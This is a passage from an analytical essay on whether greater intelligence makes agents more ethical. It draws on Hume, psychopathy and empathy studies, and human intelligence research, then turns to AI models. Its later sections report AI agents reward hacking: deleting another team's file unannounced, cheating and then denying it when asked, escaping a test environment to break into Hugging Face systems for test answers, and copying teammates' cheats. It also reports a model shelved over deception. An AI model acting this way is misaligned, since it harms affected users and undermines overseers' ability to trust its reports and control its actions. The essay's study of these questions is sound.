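But their cooperation may not benefit anyone else. The corrupt dam keeper and the building firm that pays him are also playing a repeated game. He stays silent before each flood, the firm pays him his share, and they deal honestly with each other because both want the arrangement to continue. Better foresight could make their partnership more stable and so harm the town.

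Some people have nothing to bargain with. In *Of Justice*, another section of the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but justice would not. They could own nothing, because they would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our kindness would protect them.

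Hume says people are plainly in this position with animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted by their great superiority over Native Americans to imagine themselves in the same position, and that they then threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". So he doesn't expect kindness alone to reliably restrain the strong.

The gentle treatment that Hume recommends comes from benevolence, which a purely selfish agent lacks. Such an agent would have no reason to spare a stray dog, or to avoid leaving poisonous waste for people who will live 500 years from now, because neither the dog nor those people can repay or punish it. Predicting their suffering accurately wouldn't give it a reason. Gauthier accepted a similar limit to his own theory, in which the morality that rational agents would agree to excludes animals and others who can't contribute to mutual benefit. By the first premise,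 ethics is about the best outcome for everyone affected, but self-interested cooperation leaves out many of the people and animals who most need protection.

### Can an agent understand others without caring about them?

If predicting other minds led an agent to care about them, even the helpless creatures Hume describes would be safe with it. The idea has some appeal because people often work out how someone feels by imagining themselves in the same position, and imagining pain vividly can be unpleasant. An agent that predicted people in enough detail might then find it hard to hurt them.

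Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, the ability to identify and understand what other people feel, from affective empathy, the tendency to share those feelings. This argument conflates the two. A poker player needs cognitive empathy to see that her opponent is frightened, and she may raise the stakes because of it. In terms of expected utility, understanding her opponent improves her probability estimates (P), but caring about him would require his welfare to count in her utility function (U).

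Psychopathy offers a test of whether people can understand others without caring about them, because it combines antisocial behaviour with callousness. In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), Jones, Happé and colleagues compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16: 21 with psychopathic tendencies, 21 with autism, 23 with conduct problems alone, and 31 others for comparison. To measure caring, they asked the boys to imagine hurting another boy, sometimes to get something they wanted, and to rate how much they would care about the results. To measure understanding, they told a story in which a boy hides some chocolate without realising that a girl is watching through a window, and asked where the boy in the story thinks she will look for it. They also showed animations of two triangles that seem to trick each other, and scored the boys' descriptions of what was happening.

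Some of the boys who were worse at understanding other people cared more about them. The boys with psychopathic tendencies all got full marks on the chocolate story. But when the aggression was a way of getting something, they said they would care less about the victim's feelings than the comparison boys did, and more about being "boss". The autistic boys had more trouble with both tests of understanding but cared about victims as much as the comparison boys did.

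The evidence that the boys with psychopathic tendencies understood others *normally* is weaker. Nearly everyone did well on the chocolate story, so it was too easy to reveal small differences. On the animations, the boys with psychopathic tendencies averaged 12.3 and the comparison boys 13.8, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The gap wasn't statistically significant, but with groups this small, a real difference could easily go undetected.

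A larger study used a harder test. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022) showed 204 inmates of a Spanish prison 36 photographs of people's eyes and asked them to choose which of four adjectives described each person's state of mind. The researchers found no clear link between psychopathy scores and test scores. Inmates who scored higher on the lifestyle part of a psychopathy checklist did slightly better on the test, but that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for age. The study didn't measure affective empathy, so it can't show whether inmates with higher psychopathy scores cared less about other people's feelings.

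Campos, Pasion and colleagues combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. They measured differences in standard deviations, and a negative number means less empathy.

| Group | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring higher in psychopathy | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Antisocial groups | −0.43 | −0.11 |

On these figures, a typical person with high psychopathy would have less affective empathy than about 66% of the comparison group, and less cognitive empathy than about 59%. So the popular picture of psychopaths as people who understand others perfectly but feel nothing is too simple. The two kinds of empathy probably go together to some extent in most people. But because the average deficit in understanding is modest, many callous people still understand others well.

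The figures for antisocial groups more strongly support the argument that understanding helps. These groups had little deficit in sharing other people's feelings but a larger deficit in understanding others. Some members may hurt people they would have spared if they had understood them correctly, though the figures can't show whether poor understanding came before the antisocial behavior. That explanation would fit the view that intelligence improves the conduct of agents who already care.

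How researchers measure cognitive empathy also affects the results. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, combined 72 articles covering 15,016 people and found a correlation of −0.22 between psychopathy and perspective taking, and −0.29 between psychopathy and concern for others. On the empathy questionnaire in these studies, people report whether they usually try to see things from another's point of view, not whether they *can*. A review, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, reports that in young people the link looks strongest when parents and teachers fill in the questionnaires, and small or absent when the young people do it themselves.

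The difference between being able to take someone's perspective and doing so habitually may explain much of the disagreement. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that people with marked psychopathic traits do about as well as others when they are told to take someone's perspective, and considerably worse when they aren't. *Visual perspective taking neural processing in forensic cases with high density EEG* summarises an experiment by Drayton and colleagues, which found that psychopaths represent another person's point of view when it serves their goals and can ignore it when it doesn't. One would expect this pattern if their interest in other minds were purely instrumental.

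Researchers disagree about whether deliberate effort can also produce shared feeling. Meffert and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders' brains responded weakly when they watched someone in pain, but normally when the researchers told them to imagine the pain. For *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (2013), Decety, Chen and colleagues scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of them with high psychopathy scores. They concluded that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in people with psychopathy. Even if Meffert's group is right, an offender who can share a victim's pain on instruction still needs a reason to do so when no one is instructing him.

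Understanding other people accurately can also make an agent more dangerous. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* notes that charming and manipulating people requires understanding their thoughts and feelings. Jones and colleagues warn that teaching boys with psychopathic tendencies to recognise emotions might only make them better manipulators. Sharing another person's feelings doesn't guarantee that an agent will help them either. Someone who finds a beggar's misery painful can give him money or cross the street to avoid him.

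All this evidence comes from humans, whose brains evolved to raise children and live in groups. If even humans can understand others without caring about them, we have little reason to think that understanding must produce concern in an agent with a very different history.

### Does mutual dependence have to last?

Agüera y Arcas accepts that agents have their own interests but thinks intelligence ties those interests together. He sees the history of life as a series of mergers in which simple things joined to form complex ones and could then no longer live apart. Bacteria became parts of larger cells, cells formed animals, and people formed cities. A New Yorker depends on farms, power stations and water pumps that she doesn't understand, and could no more survive alone than one of her own cells could. He thinks AI continues this series. He argues that AI systems depend on people, wheat,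 cows and human culture even more than we do, and have no reason to scheme to take our food.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow like a city, through billions of people and AI agents working together, rather than as a single enormous mind. They report that AI models trained to reason improve partly by simulating debates between different points of view.

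Hume described a similar process among people. Families adopted rules because they were useful, then several families joined into one society under common rules. As societies began to trade, they extended rules of justice to one another. An intelligent agent might notice more opportunities to gain from shared rules and trade than we do, and so have reason to cooperate with more of the world.

But an agent can depend on others without caring about their welfare. A farmer who depends on hens for eggs may still keep them in cages, because hens can stay alive and keep laying while they suffer. Agüera y Arcas makes a similar point himself when he remarks that we don't consider battery chickens big winners just because there are so many of them.

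Dependence can also end. In early nineteenth-century England, skilled textile workers helped develop and test the machines that later replaced them. Once the machines worked, factory owners found it more profitable to dismiss as many workers as they could, as quickly as possible, and they didn't need to hate the workers to do it. Agüera y Arcas also discusses a thought experiment by the futurist Martin Ford, in which aliens land on Earth, want only to be useful, and work for nothing. Businesses that employ them drive out those that don't, most people lose their jobs, and the economy collapses because the aliens buy nothing.

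People's safety would therefore depend on how long AI systems needed them. Today's systems need people to build their chips, supply their electricity and repair their machines, but Agüera y Arcas expects robots to take on an enormous range of physical work. Evans and colleagues also describe agents that copy themselves, give each copy a different task and combine the results. An agent that needs a society to think well might be able to form one from such copies, without people.

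Agüera y Arcas replies that an agent that destroyed everyone different from itself, leaving only copies, would lose much of what makes intelligence grow. He compares intelligence to an ecology, which shrinks when one kind of thing crowds out the rest. The agent would therefore have a reason to preserve some variety, perhaps including people. But many kinds of machine could provide that variety without people. An agent built to make paperclips might also decide that it was already intelligent enough and prefer to use the available metal for more paperclips.

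Evans and colleagues want institutions for AI agents in which some systems audit others and no concentration of intelligence regulates itself. Their model is the courtroom, which they say works because judges, lawyers and juries have well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Such institutions wouldn't rely on agents becoming kinder. Hobbes likewise thought agreements needed a power able to punish anyone who broke them. A fine of more than 2 for every empty crate would make filling a crate for an honest partner more profitable than leaving it empty, even in the last month of trading. The fine would also work on the stronger trader, as long as someone was strong enough to collect it from her.

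## Are more intelligent people more ethical?

Studies of intelligence and conduct are hard to interpret because people can behave well for different reasons. A trader who always delivers full crates may care about her partner, want to trade again next month, or fear a fine. Similarly, if more intelligent people behave better, they might have better moral judgement, more self-control, a clearer view of their own interests, or more concern for others. Only the last of these would make them more benevolent.

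### Cooperation in repeated games

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran experiments with 792 students at the University of Warwick. In the main experiment, the students took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The researchers put the higher scorers in one group and the lower scorers in another, without telling them why. In each round, two players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 50 and the other player earned 12. After each round, the same two people had a 75% chance of playing each other again.

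Higher and lower scorers cooperated at similar rates at first, but by the end the higher scorers were cooperating 80 to 90% of the time and the lower scorers about 40%. Much of the gap arose because lower scorers were more likely to cheat just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Cheating gained them 2 points but often led their partner to stop cooperating. Proto and his co-authors compare these small lapses to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it.

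The advantage depended on the game. In a stag hunt, where nobody can gain by abandoning a cooperative partner, both groups soon cooperated and kept doing so. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, there was only a 50% chance of another round. Players could still have sustained cooperation, which with these payoffs requires at least a (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 8% chance of another round. But apart from one session of higher scorers, both groups cooperated little.

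The two groups also gave similar reasons for cooperating, with no significant difference in how far they agreed that it was the right thing to do or that it made them feel nice. So these experiments mainly measure how well people control themselves when it serves their own interests. *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner’s dilemma games* (2025), a close replication of a later study by the same team, supports this reading. More intelligent players made fewer errors and were more likely to cooperate on condition that their partner did. But they were no more likely to cooperate in the first round, before they had any behaviour to respond to.

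One person's intelligence can still benefit someone else. *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) found that people with lower intelligence scores did better in mixed groups than among themselves, while higher scorers did worse. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that telling players about each other's intelligence reduced cooperation, because the more intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less.

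### Generosity

Giving money to strangers is better evidence of concern for others, since the giver usually gets nothing back. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) studied about 1.2 million Swedish men who had taken an intelligence test for military service at 18 or 19. They checked whether these men later gave at least 200 kronor (about $20) to a major charity, voted in the 2009 European election, or lived in a household with an environmentally friendly car.

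They also compared the brothers in 5,890 pairs of male twins. Twins usually share parents, school and neighbourhood, so these can't explain a difference between them. The table shows how much more likely each behaviour was for a man who scored one standard deviation (about 15 IQ points) higher.

| Behaviour | All men | Compared with his twin |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voted | 30% | 11% |
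| Had an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

Across all men, about 17 in 100 gave to charity, so a 41% increase brings that to about 24. The smaller figures for twins suggest that family background explains much of the link with giving and voting. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) calls the remaining link "a direct and profound impact" of intelligence. That may be right, since adjusting for income, education and family situation barely changed the twin results. But twins also differ in their friends, illnesses and some of their genes, any of which could affect both test scores and generosity.

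Of the three behaviours, giving is the best measure of concern for others. A vote counts as prosocial in this study even if the voter supports a party that wants to persecute a minority, and someone might buy a cleaner car to impress the neighbours. Elinder and Erixson also asked 581 men to rate their own altruism. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on intelligence rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic, so intelligence accounts for only about 2% of the variation in these ratings.

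Reputation may also explain some generosity. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a review of research on social class, which tends to rise with intelligence. The correlation between class and helping others was about 0.07 when people acted in public and 0.02 in private.

Laboratory experiments remove some of these complications, but their results conflict. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. Elinder and Erixson list nine studies of this and similar games. More intelligent players gave less in four of the studies and more in three, and there was no difference in the other two.

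Ponti and Rodriguez (2015), in *Social Preferences and Cognitive Reflection*, offer a possible explanation. They tested whether people check the first answer that comes to mind. In one well-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Players who did well on the test generally cared less about how the money was shared, but gave significantly more when giving cost them nothing. They seem to have noticed when they could help for free, without being more willing to make a sacrifice.

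If intelligence made people care about others, callous people should be rarer among the highly intelligent. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, tests this with three traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). None was meaningfully related to intelligence. The only exception was a small negative correlation between intelligence and the part of psychopathy that covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour, which has more to do with self-control than with concern for others. Results varied considerably between studies, so the link might be stronger in some groups.

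Reasoning may matter more in people who already care. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to give where their money will do the most good, with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the general public. On average, the effective altruists said they gave away about 16% of their income, the organ donors 10% and the public 4%.

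In a study of effective altruists and organ donors, the effective altruists were generally better at reasoning and the organ donors at empathy. Each ability independently predicted how willing people were to help distant strangers when that would do more good than helping someone close. Both groups had already chosen to make large sacrifices, so the study can't show that reasoning made anyone generous. Its results fit the more modest view that intelligence helps people who already care act better. Even so, when participants could either keep some money or give a larger amount to someone else, the organ donors were more generous than the effective altruists.

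### Crime

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) compared the intelligence test scores of 700,514 Swedish men at enlistment with their convictions for violent crime. Men with lower scores were more likely to have been convicted. The association was −0.19 across all men and −0.18 after adjusting for their families' social and economic position, but only −0.10 between full brothers. So genes or circumstances that brothers share probably explain a good part of the link. Errors in the test scores also lower the association between brothers, though the researchers found that this couldn't account for the whole drop.

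The remaining link could have little to do with benevolence. Much violence is impulsive, and people who do well at school have more to lose from a prison sentence and easier ways to earn money. More intelligent offenders may also be better at avoiding arrest. The corrupt dam keeper, who drowns people by staying silent, would count as non-violent in this study.

### Moral reasoning and moral action

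Perhaps we should measure how well people reason about morality rather than their general intelligence. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied moral reasoning by asking people about dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford in order to save his wife. He scored their reasons rather than their answers. Someone who mentioned only the risk of prison scored lower than someone who weighed the right to life against the right to property.

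Augusto Blasi's review *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) found a positive link between moral reasoning and conduct in 57 of 75 studies. In a later meta-analysis of 50 studies, Stams and colleagues (2006) found that young offenders scored about 0.76 standard deviations lower on moral judgement than other people their age. This large gap remained after they accounted for intelligence.

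Moral judgement and conduct tend to go together, though conduct might also affect judgement. A boy who steals may come to prefer moral views that excuse stealing. Blasi thought that good conduct also depended on moral identity, meaning how important being a good person is to someone's sense of who they are. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) combined 111 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour. Moral identity is partly a matter of what a person wants, so this is some evidence that motives matter as well as reasoning, though moral identity explains only about 5% of the differences in behaviour.

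Professors of ethics provide a more direct test, because they reason about morality for a living and are probably about as intelligent as their colleagues. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other departments. They asked about voting, giving to charity, donating blood and keeping in touch with one's mother, among other things. They also checked some behaviour directly, for example by sending professors emails that seemed to come from students and counting the replies.

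The ethicists held stricter views on some questions, but there was no issue on which they clearly behaved better than both of the other groups. The gap between judgement and conduct was especially wide for meat:

| Group | Said regularly eating mammals' meat is bad | Ate it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Other professors | 19% | 45% |

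The ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but only slightly less likely to have eaten it recently. This is evidence against the third premise, that an agent takes the ethical action once it identifies it. Ethicists might be mistaken about what is right, but most of them said that eating meat was bad and many ate it anyway.

Schönegger and Wagner (2019) surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and again found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on most issues. The result differed for meat, which the ethicists judged more strictly and reported eating less of.

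### Has history made people more ethical?

The economist Scott Sumner has argued that agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent, and he is cautiously optimistic that the trend will continue in machines smarter than people. Peter McCluskey, a blogger, replies in *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* that Sumner's view combines two predictions. One is that the world's most powerful agents will cooperate with one another, under ethical rules at least as advanced as ours. McCluskey thinks this is more than 90% likely. The other is that they will cooperate with humans too, and he finds the history much less reassuring on this point.

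McCluskey's distinction also affects how to measure progress. Economic output and life expectancy are fairly objective signs that people are cooperating. But we judge whether past societies cared about the right beings by our own moral standards, so changes in moral views would look like progress even if they were only changes in fashion. He gives a possible counterexample to progress: parents now allow children much less freedom to wander than they did when he was young. He compares these children to zoo animals whose keepers put safety before happiness, and can imagine AI systems treating people the same way.

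Many changes that people call moral progress have explanations besides intelligence. Slaves rebelled, workers went on strike and women campaigned for the vote, so the powerful often had selfish reasons to give way. Education may also have widened people's sympathies, as Aaronson claims, but we can't separate that effect from self-interest by looking at groups that could fight back.

### The test of farm animals

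Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about 3 points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, although researchers disagree about how far this reflects a rise in intelligence itself. Over the same period, farmers moved billions of animals into crowded sheds. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people killed fewer than 7 billion chickens for meat in 1961, about two for each person on Earth, and now kill more than 70 billion a year, about nine for each person. If greater intelligence widened human concern, the treatment of chickens should have improved, because they can't rebel, strike or vote and so depend largely on that concern for better treatment.

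This was possible partly because breeders learned to predict which birds would grow fastest. When Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, the older breed weighed 0.9 kg at eight weeks and the newer one weighed 4.2 kg. Such rapid growth leaves many modern chickens lame. The breeders used their knowledge to produce the cheap meat that farmers and shoppers wanted.

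McCluskey thinks most people already know the ethical objections to factory farming and respond mainly to cost. He credits greater wealth, not greater intelligence, with a slight improvement in the treatment of chickens. The European Union's ban on barren battery cages for hens, which took effect in 2012, fits this explanation. Rich countries can pay a little more for eggs, so a weak concern for hens is enough to change the law.

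Evidence about individuals gives somewhat more support to the idea that more intelligent people are more ethical. Gale and colleagues (2007) followed 8,170 British people who had taken an intelligence test at age 10. At age 30, 4.5% of them called themselves vegetarian, though a third of these ate fish or chicken. Each additional standard deviation of childhood intelligence raised the odds of being vegetarian by 38%, or by 20% after adjusting for sex, social class and education. A 20% increase would mean about 54 vegetarians per 1,000 people instead of 45, and some of them would have given up meat for their health.

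Arguments can also change what people eat. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned classes of university students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, compared with 29% of the others. Meat also fell from 52% to 45% of the first group's campus purchases, while the other group's purchases didn't change. This is good evidence that moral reflection can affect conduct. But the students presumably already disliked animal suffering, and the discussion gave them a reason to act on that feeling when they bought food.

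### From people to other minds

Overall, the evidence suggests that more intelligent people behave somewhat better in several ways, often because they make fewer mistakes or have more self-control. Intelligence is less strongly linked to concern for others. Even a strong correlation among people might not hold for other kinds of agents, because the correlation depends on the agents' motives.

The dam example shows why. A perfect forecast cuts the town's expected loss from 20 a night to 6 under a loyal keeper, but raises it to 44 under a corrupt one. Suppose a country has many dams, and 90% of its keepers are loyal. Towns whose keepers have perfect forecasts will lose an average of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 44 = 9.8 a night, about half the 20 lost by towns whose keepers have no forecasts. A researcher there would find that keepers with better forecasts protect their towns better on average.

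In a second country, only 40% of the keepers are loyal. Towns with perfect forecasts there lose 28.8 on average, so the correlation reverses, even though forecasts affect each type of keeper in the same way as before. With these figures, better forecasting helps the average town only if more than about 63% of keepers are loyal.

Nearly all humans descend from people who raised children, lived in groups and needed the good opinion of their neighbours, and most of us have at least some concern for others that intelligence can serve. Studies of humans therefore show how intelligence affects conduct given that mixture of motives. We can't extend their findings to an agent with a different history unless we know that its motives are similar.

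### What people believe about intelligent machines

People nevertheless tend to extend the link between intelligence and morality to machines, and Myers and Everett found that people sometimes apply it more strongly to machines than to humans. Their nine preregistered studies had 3,895 participants in total. Four were pilot studies that were only about AI, and in the five main studies participants were asked about either Tom or OmegaAI. One of the main studies was the experiment in which Tom or OmegaAI suddenly became more intelligent, and the table covers the other four.

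| Participants | What they read or rated | Effect of greater intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 695 | An agent with very high or very low intelligence or morality | Explained about 11% of the variation in ratings of how moral the agent was |
| 739 | A breakthrough that raised the agent's intelligence or morality | Raised moral ratings by 1.1 points for the AI and 0.2 for Tom, on a seven-point scale |
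| 353 | An agent that was very good or very bad at achieving its goals | Explained about 50% of the variation in moral competence and 16% in moral motivation |
| 365 | How far a breakthrough in intelligence would change the agent | Expected increases of about 1.25 standard deviations in competence and 0.9 in motivation |

In the last two of these studies, intelligence again meant only the ability to achieve goals, so participants had no reason to expect greater intelligence to come with better motives.

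The 365 people who rated the changes directly also expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy, by about 0.8 standard deviations, and more dangerous, by about 0.5. Their trust in the AI depended more on whether they expected it to be well motivated than on whether they expected it to understand morality.

All of these results concern what British participants believed about imaginary agents, not how any machine behaved. Myers and Everett accept that people who judge today's AI systems by their intelligence may often be right, because developers work hard to train their most capable models to behave well. But the same people would also trust an equally capable system that had never had that training.

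## Do AI models behave better as they become more capable?

AI models allow a different test of the argument because they don't share people's evolutionary history. They have also become much better at prediction in two years.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks a team of professional forecasters and a team of AI bots to estimate the chances of the same future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

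| Period | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer 2026 result, on questions from May to August, is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, another test. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records.

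The second premise depends on a slightly different skill, because an agent choosing between actions has to predict the results of its own choices. A model could forecast elections well and still fail to foresee who will suffer if it deletes a file. But the two skills surely overlap, so if better predictors act more ethically, AI models' behavior should have improved too.

### Moral judgement

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million answers from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), bin Ahmad and Takemoto put similar dilemmas to 52 AI models. They calculated how much each of nine factors, such as age or group size, changed the chance of being spared. For example, people spared the larger group about 60 percentage points more often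 than the smaller one.

Among open-source models, larger ones generally gave answers closer to people's. But newer versions weren't consistently closer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closer than Claude 3 Sonnet, but Claude 3.5 Haiku was further away than Claude 3 Haiku.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 versions of models. They ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. If S is the number of parameters and D is the distance from human answers across all nine factors, then on average:

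D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Making a model ten times larger reduces the distance between its judgements and human judgements by about 21%. Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounts for about half of the variation in this distance between models. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering also came closer to human judgements, and small models benefited most.

Larger models do get better at reproducing people's moral judgements, but that isn't the same as judging well. People in the experiment also tended to spare those who were fit or of high social status, so a model that ignored status would count as further from human morality. GPT-4 models spared the larger group almost every time, which also counts as a departure from human judgement, even though the first premise would usually support it. Picking the right answer to a story about a car also doesn't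 show how a model will act when it has a task to finish.

### Cheating

AI agents carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, which gives them opportunities to cheat. In this kind of cheating, usually called reward hacking, an agent exploits a flaw in how someone checks its work instead of doing the work properly. The security firm Gray Swan tests for this in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

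Gray Swan publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
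| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models are at the top of this table, as the argument would lead us to expect. But the developer seems to matter at least as much as capability. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated as often as the less capable Opus 5.5.

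Other tests from the same year give a worse impression. The UK's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five leading models. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a test.

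A more capable agent can do more damage when it cheats, so the rate of cheating isn't enough to measure conduct. Suppose an older model cheats in 8% of its tasks and a newer one in 2%, but each of the newer model's cheats does ten times as much damage. The newer model's expected damage per task is then 2.5 times the older model's.

How often an agent cheats also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that someone had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, although the agents with cheating neighbours were no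 less intelligent.

### Developers also train models to behave well

Developers make their models more capable and also train them to be honest, refuse harmful requests and stay within their instructions. They have good reason to take the most care with their most capable models, because these attract the most users and could do the most harm. So even if capability had no effect on conduct, the most capable models might still behave best.

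Takemoto tried to allow for this by comparing newer and older models of the same size. If training methods had improved, the newer ones should have come closer to human judgements, but they didn't. This check is limited because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and because a developer can train its large models more carefully than its small ones in the same year. Takemoto also preferred models already trained to follow instructions, because those without this training often gave unreliable answers. The study therefore doesn't show how a large model without it would judge.

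Developers also choose which models to release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems reportedly included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table.

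If developers withhold capable models that behave badly, capability and good conduct will look more closely linked among released models than they are. The shelved model also suggests that models don't automatically behave better as they become more capable, since OpenAI needed to hold a new flagship model to a separate standard.

### Cooperation in games

Economic games show how agents behave when they can gain at others' expense. In one common example, the public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and can keep them or put them in a shared fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among all four. A player who contributes therefore loses 50 points overall, while the other three gain 50 each.

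*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with versions that reason at length before answering. Each model played a single public goods game 100 times.

| Developer | Ordinary model contributed | Reasoning version contributed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 100% | 2% |
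| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking) | 99% | 93% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in every model family, though only slightly in Claude. The two versions may differ in their safety training as well as in how much they reason. But Li and Shirado avoided this problem in another test by making GPT-4o break its decision into steps. Its contribution rate fell from 96% with one step to 33% with fifteen.

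In repeated games, greater reasoning ability left everyone worse off. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by relying on their contributions.

This is fairly strong evidence that more reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more generous, but weaker evidence that it makes a model selfish. In one trial, one of the steps GPT-4o wrote for itself was to make sure of its own interest, which may have focused it on its own score. Nobody suffers when a player loses points, and a model could reasonably treat a request to play a game as a request to win it.

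More recent reasoning models seem strategic rather than simply greedy. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 with models that don't reason at length. The reasoning models responded more strongly to the other player's strategy. They also cooperated every time in a "harmony game", where cooperating is best for both the player and the group, while the other models sometimes failed to. So reasoning helped them identify when cooperation benefited them. Selfish and benevolent agents would both cooperate in that game, so the result doesn't show which kind the models resemble.

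*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) separates skill from motive more clearly. In the study, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. The models scored fairly similarly in games that tested coordination or strategic thinking, but their overall rate of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in their opponents' behavior don't fully explain this gap, because in the round after an opponent had cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

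A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. As both companies' models became more capable, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

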